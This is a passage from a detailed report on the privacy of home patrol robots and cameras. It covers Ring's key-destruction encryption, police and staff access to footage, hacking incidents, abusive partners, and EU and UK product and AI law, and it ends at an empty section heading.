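2. The group's members derive a series of keys from a shared secret. A root key produces 24-hour keys, each of those produces one-hour keys, and each of those produces five-minute keys. A day therefore has 288 five-minute keys, and an eight-minute patrol would use two or three of them.
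3. The camera encrypts every frame with the current five-minute key before sending it to Ring.
4. Ring's copy of the secrets is in an enclave, an isolated part of a server that staff cannot log in to. The enclave releases a five-minute key only to a service that needs it for a feature on the owner's account, such as searching video. The service decrypts the video, analyses it and wipes the key from its memory.
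5. As each five-minute key becomes 24 hours old, the enclave destroys the means of producing it. Ring keeps no backups of the database that holds these secrets.
6. The owner's phone, tablet and browser keep their own keys and can still open the clip.

Step 5 relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If the enclave holds a secret *s*₀, it computes *s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀), saves *s*₁ in its place and discards *s*₀. It can produce later keys from *s*₁, but nobody who steals *s*₁ can calculate *s*₀ or the keys that came from it. Deletion is continuous, so if the robot filmed the cleaner at 10.14 on Tuesday, Ring should no longer be able to decrypt that part of the video from about the same time on Wednesday.

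The owner can give Ring temporary access to old recordings. If the owner plays a week-old clip, the app sends Ring the key it needs to prepare the video for playback, and Ring discards the key afterwards. Features that process old recordings work the same way. If the owner turned on video search in August, Ring's servers could analyse the March clips of the friend, months after Ring had destroyed its own keys to them. Ring cannot start this by itself, because the app sends a key only after the owner chooses an action that requires it.

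Even after a day, TAKE still lets Ring tell when a camera recorded, because Ring stores readable information such as timestamps alongside the encrypted video. The white paper describes how Ring protects video but gives no retention period for text descriptions. It also excludes videos that the owner shares outside the system. If the owner posts the friend's clip to a neighbourhood group, the posted copy is not affected when Ring destroys its key.

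Older cameras cannot encrypt video for this system themselves, so Ring does it when the video reaches its servers. The phased rollout began in September 2026. Changing the encryption affects only new recordings, so if the invented household's robot were a Ring product and the owner joined TAKE on 1 December, the archive would contain some video under the old encryption until late May.

### End-to-end encryption and what it costs

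Ring has offered end-to-end encryption as an option since 2021. Turning it on removes Ring's cloud from the camera's encryption group, so Ring never has a key to the video, even for the first 24 hours.

| | Earlier default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring can open a new clip | Yes | For up to 24 hours, for active features | No |
| Ring can open a week-old clip | Yes | Only if the owner's app lends the key | No |
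| Video search, text descriptions and cloud-based alerts | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Sharing the camera with another user | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Live view and playback | Available | Available | Available |
| How long the owner can watch | Full retention period | Full retention period | Full retention period |

The last row matters most to the weekend friend. End-to-end encryption would stop Ring's employees and software from accessing video of the friend in bed, but the owner could still watch the clip at the end of August. Friends generally know the owner and not the company's staff, so they may care more about how long the video is kept than about either kind of encryption.

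If the other adult in the household has access to the robot as a shared user, the owner removes that access by turning on end-to-end encryption. Only the owner can then see what the robot recorded, unless the couple use one account. TAKE allows sharing, but a new shared user cannot open recordings from before they joined. This protects past guests from additional viewers, but it also prevents an adult who joins in June from checking what the robot filmed of them in March.

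Ring's Drone Cam is harder to encrypt than a doorbell because it navigates through the cloud. End-to-end encryption could protect its saved clips, but not the data that the servers must interpret to keep the drone from hitting furniture.

Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by analysing video inside the home. Apple's service uses a hub in the house to detect people, then stores the video with end-to-end encryption. Google says that Face Match, which recognises people who use some of its smart displays, sends the company no video or images after setup. Ring's customers lose search and descriptions under end-to-end encryption because Ring chose to run those features on its own servers, not because encryption rules them out.

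### The criticism and Ring's case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), which has campaigned for stronger encryption on Ring cameras, argued that keeping the keys on customers' devices would protect their video from hackers and make the police ask the owner for it. When Ring introduced the option a year later, EFF called it a necessary step but said it should be the default.

TAKE does not meet the demand the EFF has made since 2020, because the company still has a usable key to every recording for its first 24 hours. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Cold TAKE*, for the EFF, that the system may add a "speed bump" for anyone seeking access to full video, but falls well short of the privacy people should expect from security cameras.

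Cloud software needs only seconds to search a clip, describe it or compare the faces in it, so that day is long enough for Ring's services to analyse everything the robot records. Destroying the key afterwards prevents later analysis but does not erase the results the software has already saved.

Ring argues that TAKE gives customers much of the privacy of end-to-end encryption without taking away features they use. It compares the system to a house lock whose maker keeps no copy of the key and whose owner lends one to a handyman for as long as a job takes. The analogy fits only clips that are more than a day old, because Ring does have a copy of the key to newer ones.

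Ring's better argument is that TAKE will eventually protect customers who never open the settings, whereas customers have to find and choose end-to-end encryption and accept the loss of features. The 2023 FTC case shows why default protection is worth having. According to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026), the regulator said that a former employee had viewed thousands of videos belonging to female customers. Amazon denied breaking the law and agreed to pay $5.8 million. If TAKE works as Ring describes, an employee could not browse a customer's archive from previous months, because the company would have no keys to it.

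Users still largely have to trust that it works that way. *Ring is throwing away its key to your videos* (Folgner, 2026) points out that the white paper contains no independent audit, though part of the system uses Messaging Layer Security, a public standard that anyone can examine. Folgner is sceptical of Ring but thinks the company has given up something real, because it cannot recover a destroyed key, unlike a policy, which it could quickly rewrite.

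The system also has a weak point before the key is destroyed, because the enclave protects the secrets but the services that decrypt and analyse the video run outside it. Ring describes several controls on those services and says it is exploring ways to run them in enclaves too. Until it does, protection during the first day depends more on Ring's access rules than on encryption.

The Guthrie case shows how stronger encryption can hinder an investigation. Suppose a Ring doorbell under TAKE had recorded the masked person, and engineers had found the leftover file several days later. Ring's key would have expired on 2 February, so the engineers could have recovered the file but not opened it. Investigators would have needed one of the owner's devices or another way to recover the owner's key. That is a serious loss in a kidnapping case, but the same restriction protects residents and guests,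 as intended, on the thousands of patrols that film only them.

### Asking for a clip or its deletion

The easiest way for the weekend friend to get the clips deleted is to ask the owner. The robot's 12 patrols on the Saturday and Sunday produced 96 minutes of video, which the owner can delete without watching by selecting those two dates in the app. If nobody broke in that weekend, the owner loses nothing. The friend can ask to see the empty dates in the app, but somebody may still have a copy on their phone.

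The cleaner's visits are also easy to find, because they are all on Tuesdays. In the UK, an owner who is outside the household exemption commits an offence under section 173 of the Data Protection Act 2018 if they destroy the video to avoid giving the cleaner a copy.

The cleaner may want the video kept. If the owner alleges in April that something went missing in March, a clip of the cleaner mopping the kitchen could be useful evidence. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people insist that a controller keep data they need for a legal claim, even when the controller no longer needs it. But if video is kept for only 72 hours, a clip recorded on Tuesday would be gone by Friday, probably before anyone made an allegation. This is a real disadvantage of short retention, but a poor reason to keep six months of everybody's video. The owner can save a particular clip when a dispute begins, and deleting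 the rest leaves the owner no footage to use selectively against the cleaner.

A guest who asks the maker to delete video faces a harder problem, because the company organises video by customer account and the guest has no account. The company could search by face, computing a faceprint from a photograph the guest sends and comparing it with the faces in its customers' recordings. But a guest who objected to face analysis would then have to undergo it to have the video deleted, and the search would also analyse the faces of everyone else in the recordings.

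The search would also be unreliable. At the false-match rate of one in 1,000 used in the earlier example, comparing the guest with a million other people's faces would produce about 1,000 wrong matches. If the company acted on them, it might show the guest the inside of strangers' homes or delete strangers' recordings. The search could also miss a clip in which the guest was half turned away.

European law does not require a faceprint search to find someone's footage. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot identify someone in its data need not collect more information merely to comply with the regulation, but the person may supply details that make identification possible. The EDPB advises people who want footage to say when they entered the filmed area. For a guest in a home, the address, date and approximate time would normally be enough to find the footage without a faceprint.

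With those details, Ring could find the encrypted file from its timestamp and delete it without opening it. But it could not tell whether the person asking was in the clip. A burglar could pose as a guest to have the evidence erased, and someone planning a burglary could ask for a copy to see the inside of the house. After 24 hours, Ring would need the owner to open the clip or confirm the visit. A guest who has fallen out with the owner may therefore get no help from Ring, because it has no key and the owner does not want to share one.

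## Who besides the owner can obtain the footage?

People without an account can still obtain a robot's video. The police can ask for it, company staff and contractors may see it in their work, and hackers may break in. Most safeguards depend on the owner, because companies ask the owner for consent and notify them of requests. These safeguards do little for a guest and nothing for a partner who needs protection from the owner.

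### Police requests

Suppose in April the police suspect the weekend friend of an assault on the Saturday night in March, and want to know whether the friend was in the spare room at eleven. They can ask the owner, who may hand over the clip without a warrant and without telling the friend. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts the government and people acting for it, but not an owner who filmed for private reasons and volunteers the video.

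If the owner refuses, the police can go to the maker. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits a company that stores customers' files from disclosing the contents, but the police can compel disclosure with a search warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. The Act's wording also allows orders that require less evidence for some stored files, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for stored emails. Ring applies the same rule to video. A company may also disclose a file if the subscriber consents. In the invented household, the owner is the subscriber, so the company does not need the friend's agreement.

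The Act also has an emergency exception, which Vantine quotes. A company may, but need not, disclose footage without a warrant or consent if it believes in good faith that there is "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" and that disclosure cannot wait. A month-old assault would not qualify. No judge reviews the request first, so the decision depends on what the officer tells the company. Ring used the exception 11 times in roughly the first half of 2022, according to EFF. That is a small number, but it does not show how many were real emergencies, and EFF (2024) doubts that either Ring or the police can be trusted to judge.

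Ring says in its current guidelines for police that it releases video only with a search warrant or in an emergency. With a subpoena, which usually gets no real review by a judge, police can obtain at most account details such as a name, address, billing record and some usage information. Ring normally tells the owner before it complies with a legal demand, or afterwards in an emergency, but the guidelines don't provide for telling a friend who appears in the footage. Ring can preserve data for 90 days at the request of the police, and for another 90 if they extend the request.

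Ring's newer encryption destroys the company's keys after 24 hours. Ring now says that where this system or end-to-end encryption is on, it can give the police only non-video information. Ubergizmo reports that both of Ring's patrol robots will use the new system. If the police sent Ring a preservation request in April for a clip from March, Ring would therefore save a file it could not open, and the police would have to take their warrant to the owner. No court appears to have decided whether a judge could order Ring to use its key during the first 24 hours.

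In the friend's case, the police might not need the video. If the maker kept a readable log showing a person in the spare room at eleven, they would learn most of what they want to know from that.

### Ring's tools for asking owners

Ring has also given the police ways to ask owners for video in bulk. Officers used to email users of Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing local alerts and clips. According to Vantine, Ring replaced these emails with a tool called Request for Assistance after complaints that the police were neglecting the warrant process. Ring withdrew the tool in January 2024.

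A similar tool, Community Requests, returned in 2025. Police departments send requests through Axon, a company that sells body cameras and evidence software. WBUR (2025) reports that Axon reviews the requests and stores the video that owners send. Each request needs an active case number and a time limit. According to Police1, it goes to users in a specific area. Owners can opt out of seeing requests, and the police cannot see who declined.

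In October 2025 Ring announced that it would connect the same programme to Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read number plates in more than 5,000 US cities. Public unease grew after Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 for Search Party, a feature that uses customers' cameras to find lost dogs. Ring (2026) cancelled the Flock plan on 12 February, saying that it would take more time and resources than expected and that no customer's video had ever gone to Flock. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the connection had never been live. Two weeks later, Congressman Krishnamoorthi (2026) wrote to Ring about a statement to its employees that Search Party or similar features would expand to "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

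Community Requests continued after the cancellation, and police departments are still joining Ring's network. A Wisconsin department joined Neighbors in August (Raflik, 2026, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*). Owners can control the requests in the app (Consumer Reports, *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*).

Ring designed its tools for police video requests around doorbells, and a detective who wants to trace a car will rarely need video of a bedroom. If a request reaches the owner of a patrol robot, the limits on it protect the owner from pressure, but a cleaner or friend who appears in the footage has no say in whether the owner shares it.

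### What *Carpenter* leaves open

For decades US courts held that people lose their constitutional protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records under a court order that required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that acquiring seven days or more of such records was a search and generally needed a warrant. It called the decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

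There is a good case for extending *Carpenter* to a robot's video, because the video shows the inside of a home, which the Fourth Amendment protects most strongly. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required a warrant even for a heat sensor that police pointed at a house from the street. The main counterargument is that an owner chooses to buy a robot and subscribe to its video history, whereas phones send out their location without any decision by the user. That seems a weak reason to give a bedroom clip less protection than an email.

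Courts' treatment of the log of who was in which room is harder to predict. Six months of entries trace people's habits much as the phone records in *Carpenter* did, but within one house. A company might classify the log as usage information and release it in response to a subpoena. *Carpenter* also leaves open how the police may obtain less than seven days of records, such as the log of a weekend visit. It does not settle whether a guest, who is not the company's customer, can object.

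### Guests and residents who object

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so the friend cannot rely on a violation of the owner's rights. But as an overnight guest, the friend has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the house under *Minnesota v. Olson*. Visitors on business may have none. In *Minnesota v. Carter* (1998), an officer looked through a gap in a closed blind and saw two visitors bagging cocaine with the tenant. They had been there for about two and a half hours and had no earlier connection with the home. The Supreme Court held that they could not challenge the search. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that almost all social guests could bring such a challenge.

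On that view, the friend's sister is probably protected when she visits for the afternoon. The cleaner has a weaker claim because the visits are commercial, although someone who has come every Tuesday for months has a much closer connection than the visitors had in *Carter*.

These rights apply only to searches by the government, so they give the friend almost no protection if the owner volunteers an existing clip. But if the police ask the owner to send the robot upstairs to see who is in the spare room, the owner would be acting for the police, and the friend could argue that the flight was a search of a guest's bedroom.

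Residents may disagree about helping the police. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife agreed to a search of the family home while her husband stood at the door and refused. The Supreme Court held that the search was unreasonable as to him. It confirmed in *Fernandez v. California* (2014) that the person objecting normally has to be present. So if the owner invites officers in but another adult resident refuses at the door, the officers need a warrant or an emergency.

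Officers might then ask the owner to fly the robot through the house while they watch on the owner's phone. They would see the same rooms as if they had entered, despite the other adult's refusal, so the reasoning in *Randolph* ought to apply, though no court appears to have ruled on this. Stored clips, however, are in an account that only the owner controls, and the owner can send them from anywhere, so the other adult's objection is much more effective before a patrol than after it.

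### Ring's staff and the FTC case

A company's employees can view customers' video without a warrant if their employer gives them access. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that, until September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's video, whether or not their jobs required it. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading and sharing them.

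According to the complaint, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women between June and August 2017, and looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". A colleague reported him, but a supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring later dismissed the employee. A robot with named patrol points would make that kind of search easier, since each clip could carry the name of a room.

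The FTC alleges further abuses while Ring was restricting staff access in stages. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find and watch her recordings. In May 2018 another employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. From February 2019, most staff needed a customer's consent to access their recordings. The FTC says Ring cannot know how often staff misused their access before then, because it did not monitor them and learned of these incidents only when people reported them.

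According to the complaint, Ring's staff and contractors also labelled people and objects in customers' videos to train its software to recognise them. Ring relied on long terms of service that, before December 2017, did not say people would review the recordings. From January 2018, it used only public videos and those from people who had agreed in writing.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 16 June 2023) imposed a judgment of $5.8 million. The FTC later sent 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. Ring had 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and labelled for research, and 90 days to delete faceprints from the same period and any models built from the recordings. If deleting a model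 was technically infeasible, Ring's chief executive had to explain why under oath.

For 20 years, Ring must also run a privacy and security programme and have outside assessors review it. It must log staff access to video, encrypt recordings and report serious breaches to the FTC. Staff may view a private recording only to comply with the law, investigate illegal activity, handle Ring's own legal claims, or prevent harm or financial loss, or with the express consent of an authorised user. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

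The order should cover the Drone Cam, because it applies to internet-connected security cameras that Ring sells mainly for home use. Ring must therefore test the drone for vulnerabilities before launch. The Rover, which Ring sells to businesses, is probably not covered, and neither are other companies' robots. The order also has a gap for guests. An authorised user is the account holder or someone the account holder has given access, so the owner can agree to let Ring's staff watch a guest.

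Ring now says that its staff cannot view live streams, and that its researchers see only public videos and videos from people who have given explicit permission. The order gives outsiders some way to check these claims, which they lack for most robot makers' promises.

### Labelling workers and remote operators

Video can also leave a company through its contractors. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* described pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken in homes in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, which pays workers around the world to label images used to train AI. Workers in Venezuela had posted some of the pictures in online groups. iRobot said that these were development robots with a visible recording label, that the people using them had agreed to send in data, and that it was ending its relationship with the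 contractor responsible.

The leak shows that people who consent to "training" learn little about who will see the footage. Someone who expects a computer to study the video may have agreed, without realising it, to let a stranger on another continent see them in the bathroom. The leak does not show that the Roombas on sale were sending out such pictures.

A remotely operated robot lets strangers see inside the home as part of the service. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that anyone ordering Neo would have to agree to let human operators see into the home, and that operators would do most of the work at first. The company promises several limits on this access. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can set the hours when an operator may take over, blur people's faces and bar the robot from certain rooms while it is under remote control. BGR's *Your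 Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that operators connect only when the owner asks.

According to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company also does not sell the data or use it to build a profile, and owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. This opt-out is hard to reconcile with Børnich's condition, unless it lets owners refuse the use of their data for training but not the operators.

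These are sensible limits for an owner, but a guest would have to ask the owner to apply them. Two of them also protect less than they seem to. A ban on entering the spare room under remote control may still allow the robot to go in by itself, and the robot may have to compare faces to blur only the people who object. Blurring everyone unless the task requires a face would be simpler.

TechRadar also reports a Reddit user's fear that the police could order an operator to search a house through Neo while the owner is out. A related case suggests that this fear is plausible. In *The Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI had obtained orders requiring a company to turn on the microphone in a car's emergency-assistance system. A federal appeals court ruled against the FBI, but only because listening in disabled the service the customer was paying for. A court might allow such an order if the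 surveillance left the service working. Steering a robot through a home would be a search and would normally require a warrant, as sending officers in would.

### Hackers

Hackers can obtain footage through the owner's account or through a flaw in the robot or its servers. According to the FTC's case against Ring, attackers used the first method to break into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020, by trying passwords stolen from other websites or by guessing. In at least 910 of those accounts, they went further, for example by watching live or stored video. Indoor cameras were a small part of Ring's range but made up about 40% of the 1,250 devices in those accounts. Some attackers spoke through the cameras to threaten people, including children in their bedrooms.

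At that time fewer than 2% of Ring customers had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Ring now requires it for every account. The requirement makes stolen passwords much less useful, but does not help if the company's own servers give the wrong person access.

Robot vacuums with cameras provide the closest recent evidence on that risk. In 2024 security researchers showed that they could take over several Ecovacs models from nearby over Bluetooth and reach their cameras and microphones. Ecovacs at first played down the findings and later promised software updates. Separately, Australia's ABC reported that hackers had taken control of Ecovacs robots in several US cities in May 2024 and shouted abuse through the speakers. In September 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency reported that three of the six robot vacuums it tested had weaknesses that could expose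 pictures or let an outsider use the camera.

The Verge described a larger flaw in February 2026. A man trying to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller found that DJI's servers also gave him access to nearly 7,000 robots belonging to other people, in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of the homes. DJI said it had already found the problem itself and fixed it with two automatic updates that month, though The Verge reported that some lesser flaws remained.

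The DJI flaw is the more worrying precedent for patrol robots. Ring's attackers had to break into accounts one at a time, but one mistake on DJI's servers exposed thousands of homes at once. A drone that navigates through the cloud also relies on its maker's servers to stop customers from accessing one another's devices. Encrypting stored video cannot fully prevent such exposure, because a hacker who controls the robot can watch live and choose which room to view.

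### Partners and former partners

In an abusive relationship, the owner may be the one who misuses the robot. Freed and colleagues interviewed 89 people for *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), including survivors of abuse by a partner and professionals who help them. The researchers found that abusers often needed no technical skill, because they owned the victim's devices or accounts or could log in to them, and the software treated them as legitimate users.

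In 2018 a British court jailed Ross Cairns for stalking his estranged wife. After moving out, he had listened to her through a tablet on the kitchen wall, using an app for the family's home-control system, which he had helped to set up. A patrol robot would have let him look into the other rooms as well.

Few homes have a security robot, so it is hard to say how often this would happen, but domestic abuse is common. The Office for National Statistics estimated that 4.8% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced it in the year to March 2024. The burglary rate there is about 1.3% of households. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts people and the other households, and because much domestic abuse does not involve a partner who lives in the same home or uses a camera. Even so, a robot bought for protection against burglars will quite often be in a home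 where someone has more to fear from the account holder.

Requiring the owner's consent does not protect the other people in a home where the owner is the abuser. Asking the owner before releasing a clip, or alerting the owner to a new login, only keeps the abuser informed. Encryption does not help either if the owner holds the keys. Ring's shared users can view and download recordings, but they cannot delete them or change the robot's settings, and the owner can remove these users at any time. The other adult might therefore be able to watch recordings that show them being followed, but not stop the patrols in the app.

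The other adult can still shut the robot in a cupboard or unplug its dock, but the owner would notice, and an abuser who suddenly loses control over someone may become more dangerous. If the owner has moved out, the person who stays should take over the account, but that is difficult when only the owner can authorise the change. Someone planning to leave may do better to speak to a domestic abuse service before touching the robot.

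### How likely and how serious is each route?

The likelihoods in this table are rough judgements for an ordinary household, since nobody publishes comparable rates.

| Who obtains the footage | How likely | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Low, unless they are investigating someone in the home | Can decide a criminal case, usually through a few relevant clips |
| Company staff | Low at Ring under the 2023 order; hard to check at other makers | A stranger sees intimate video, and the victim may never learn of it |
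| Labelling workers | Low, unless the owner has agreed to share video for training | As for staff, with a greater risk of copies spreading online |
| Remote operators | Nearly certain if the robot needs them, otherwise very low | A stranger can look around the home and may be able to handle things in it |
| Hackers | Low for any one home, but one flaw can expose thousands | Live pictures, sound and a floor plan, sometimes followed by threats |
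| A partner or former partner | Low in most homes, high where there is already abuse | Repeated tracking by someone who knows the victim and can act on it |

Misuse by a partner deserves the most concern. It does not require a flaw in the system and can continue for months. The partner also knows where to find the victim, whereas a contractor who sees the same clip probably does not know whose house it is. Hackers are the next greatest concern because they can reach many homes at once.

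The people on camera may differ over who they least want to obtain the footage. A cleaner with uncertain immigration status may fear the police most, and EFF has warned that Ring video could end up in immigration cases. A friend of the owner may be most afraid of the owner sharing a clip, which requires no warrant or hacking. Anyone with a link the owner created can watch and download a Ring recording.

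Deleting video after 72 hours would greatly reduce what the police, staff or hackers could take from the archive. It would do much less to protect the other adult in the home from an abusive owner, who can send the robot upstairs at any time and watch live.

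## What must the robot's maker do under current AI, product and consumer law?

The maker's staff can look through bedroom footage, and hackers can control other people's robots, only if the maker's systems allow it. Several laws now regulate how companies build and sell these systems, whether or not the household exemption covers the owner. But many of these laws give rights only to "the user" or "the customer", which excludes the friend visiting for the weekend.

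### Face comparison under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and requires openness about some others. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which is anyone who uses the system other than for a personal, non-professional activity. A homeowner with a patrol robot is therefore not a deployer and has no duties under the Act. This is probably true even if the robot records a cleaner, since hiring one does not make guarding one's own house a professional activity. An owner who lets the spare room to paying guests may lose the exception. The maker's duties are the same whoever buys the robot.

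Remote biometric identification is one of the high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system belongs in this category if it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

The robot in the invented household seems to meet all these conditions. It names the residents it recognises, and it compares each face with the four that the owner enrolled. The Commission accepts a database of even one person. The friend reading in bed takes no part in the comparison. According to the draft, people participate only if they knowingly present themselves to the sensor, and being told about the system is not enough. Hearing a drone on the stairs is not enough either.

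The Commission does exempt one kind of household face scanner, a system at the entrance that lets in people who agreed to register. Because these people choose to stand in front of the camera, the Commission treats the system as biometric verification, which confirms that people are who they claim to be. A patrol robot doesn't fit this example because it goes looking for people. The draft's high-risk category also extends beyond public places and includes a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property.

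The draft's wording covers the home robot, though a maker could argue that lawmakers did not have homes in mind. The Act's recitals justify strict rules by pointing to systems that may scan large numbers of people, and a house has only a few. Some of the duties also fit homes poorly. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent, trained people have confirmed it. That makes sense in a police control room, but no family will bring in two trained reviewers to check a match. Article 12 requires the system to log the input data behind each match, so a compliant home robot might keep more data about people than it does now. Rather than expect households to run two-person checks, makers may well leave face comparison out of European models or persuade the Commission to add an exception.

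The Act also exempts a system from its high-risk rules if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which the Commission describes as evaluating personal aspects such as their movements or performance at work. A weekly report on how long the cleaner spent in each room is probably profiling, but an alert about an unfamiliar face probably isn't.

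A maker can avoid the category by detecting people without identifying them. The Commission's examples of systems outside it include thermal cameras that detect people's presence and drones that search for missing people without using biometric data. Following someone by the colour of their jacket also falls outside the category, but recognising them by their gait falls within it.

| What the robot does | Position under the AI Act |
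|---|---|
| Detects that somebody is in a room | Not high-risk |
| Opens the door to enrolled residents who face the camera | Verification, so not high-risk |
| Compares every face it passes with enrolled faces | Probably high-risk |
| Sorts people into adults and children by their faces | Biometric categorisation; probably not high-risk, because the category concerns more sensitive traits |
| Infers anger or intentions from a face, voice or gait | Emotion recognition; high-risk |
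| Infers the emotions of people at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Deduces race, religion or sexual orientation from a face | Banned |
| Talks with people | The maker must ensure they know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

The ban on reading workers' emotions could apply inside a home, because the home is a nanny's or cleaner's workplace. A maker that advertised that its robot could tell when a nanny was losing her temper would probably violate the ban, though it might argue that the feature was for the child's safety.

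The Act also requires a system's deployer to tell people when the system categorises them or infers their emotions (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). The invented household has no deployer, so the Act would not require anyone to tell guests if the robot sorted them by age or guessed their moods.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the Act, including the rule about machines that talk with people, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

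Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

The delay may last much longer for some robots. If a maker sells one unit of a model in the EU before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A model launched in Europe in 2027 could compare guests' faces for years under the old rules. Adding face comparison later through a software update ought to count as a significant change, since it gives the robot a new purpose, but the amendments do not mention that case.

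A ban in force since 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate or alter intimate pictures of real people without their explicit consent. It does little to protect a guest whom a robot films undressing, because the robot records a real scene. Brightening the clip is also outside the ban, which excludes enhancements that expose no more of the body.

A robot could also be high-risk as a product if its AI is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the product's safety. A drone's obstacle avoidance could be a safety component, because a failure might injure the child. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that makers may assess the basic safety of radio equipment themselves, so a typical robot probably doesn't meet the second condition. The Commission expects most smart-home appliances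 to fall outside the high-risk rules. If a robot counts as machinery, the amendments leave its AI safety requirements to the EU's machinery rules, which must include them by 2 August 2028.

### Security rules for connected products

Since 1 August 2025 the EU's radio-equipment rules have required most internet-connected wireless products to protect networks and personal data. A robot camera needs safeguards such as access controls before its maker can sell it in the EU. Under Article 3(3)(e) of the Radio Equipment Directive, the privacy safeguards must protect "the user and the subscriber". The owner is both, and the other adult is a user if they operate the robot, but the friend is not a user. The rules exempt equipment covered by EU aviation law from the privacy requirement, and it is not obvious whether that includes a drone that never leaves the house.

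From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to design connected products to be secure by default, fix vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act lists home security cameras as "important" products, whose makers must either follow approved European standards or have an outside body assess the product. It also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, so the servers that steer a cloud-dependent drone count as part of the drone.

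The most useful rule for the people on camera is in the Act's first annex. Where the maker's risk assessment shows the rule to be relevant, a product may process only data that is adequate, relevant and limited to what its intended purpose requires. This resembles the GDPR's data-minimisation principle, but it applies to the design of the machine. It applies whether or not the maker is a controller, and whoever is recorded, so it could protect the friend even when the owner is exempt. However, the maker defines the intended purpose, so a company that sells "home awareness" instead of burglar detection can justify collecting much more data. National authorities enforce the rule, and the friend has no personal right to do so.

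Part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a maker has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, send fuller details within 72 hours, and inform affected users. The duty also covers severe security incidents, but a harmless discovery, such as that of the man who gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums, would not by itself trigger the 24-hour deadline. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

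The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, governs access to the robot's data. Robots placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to give users easy access. Before the sale, the buyer must be told what data the robot will generate, whether it stores the data on a remote server and for how long. After the sale, the user can obtain the data and have the maker pass it to another company. These rights clearly cover readings such as the robot's position, but they may not cover the video, because a recital in the Act excludes content that users record.

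The Data Act could help the other adult. It counts anyone who owns the product as a user, and under one of its recitals, each co-owner should have access to the data they generate. If the couple bought the robot together, the other adult has a good argument for access without the account holder's permission. The friend gains nothing and might lose some privacy if the owner obtained a more detailed log. The maker still needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it hands over personal data about someone other than the user. These rules may change, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating amendments to the Data Act and the GDPR.

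The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act is much narrower. Since 29 April 2024, it has required makers of consumer connected products to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The password rule addresses an old weakness of home cameras and benefits everyone in the house. But the Act does not limit what a product records, so a robot could meet all three requirements and still upload video of every patrol and keep it for 180 days.

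### The Federal Trade Commission

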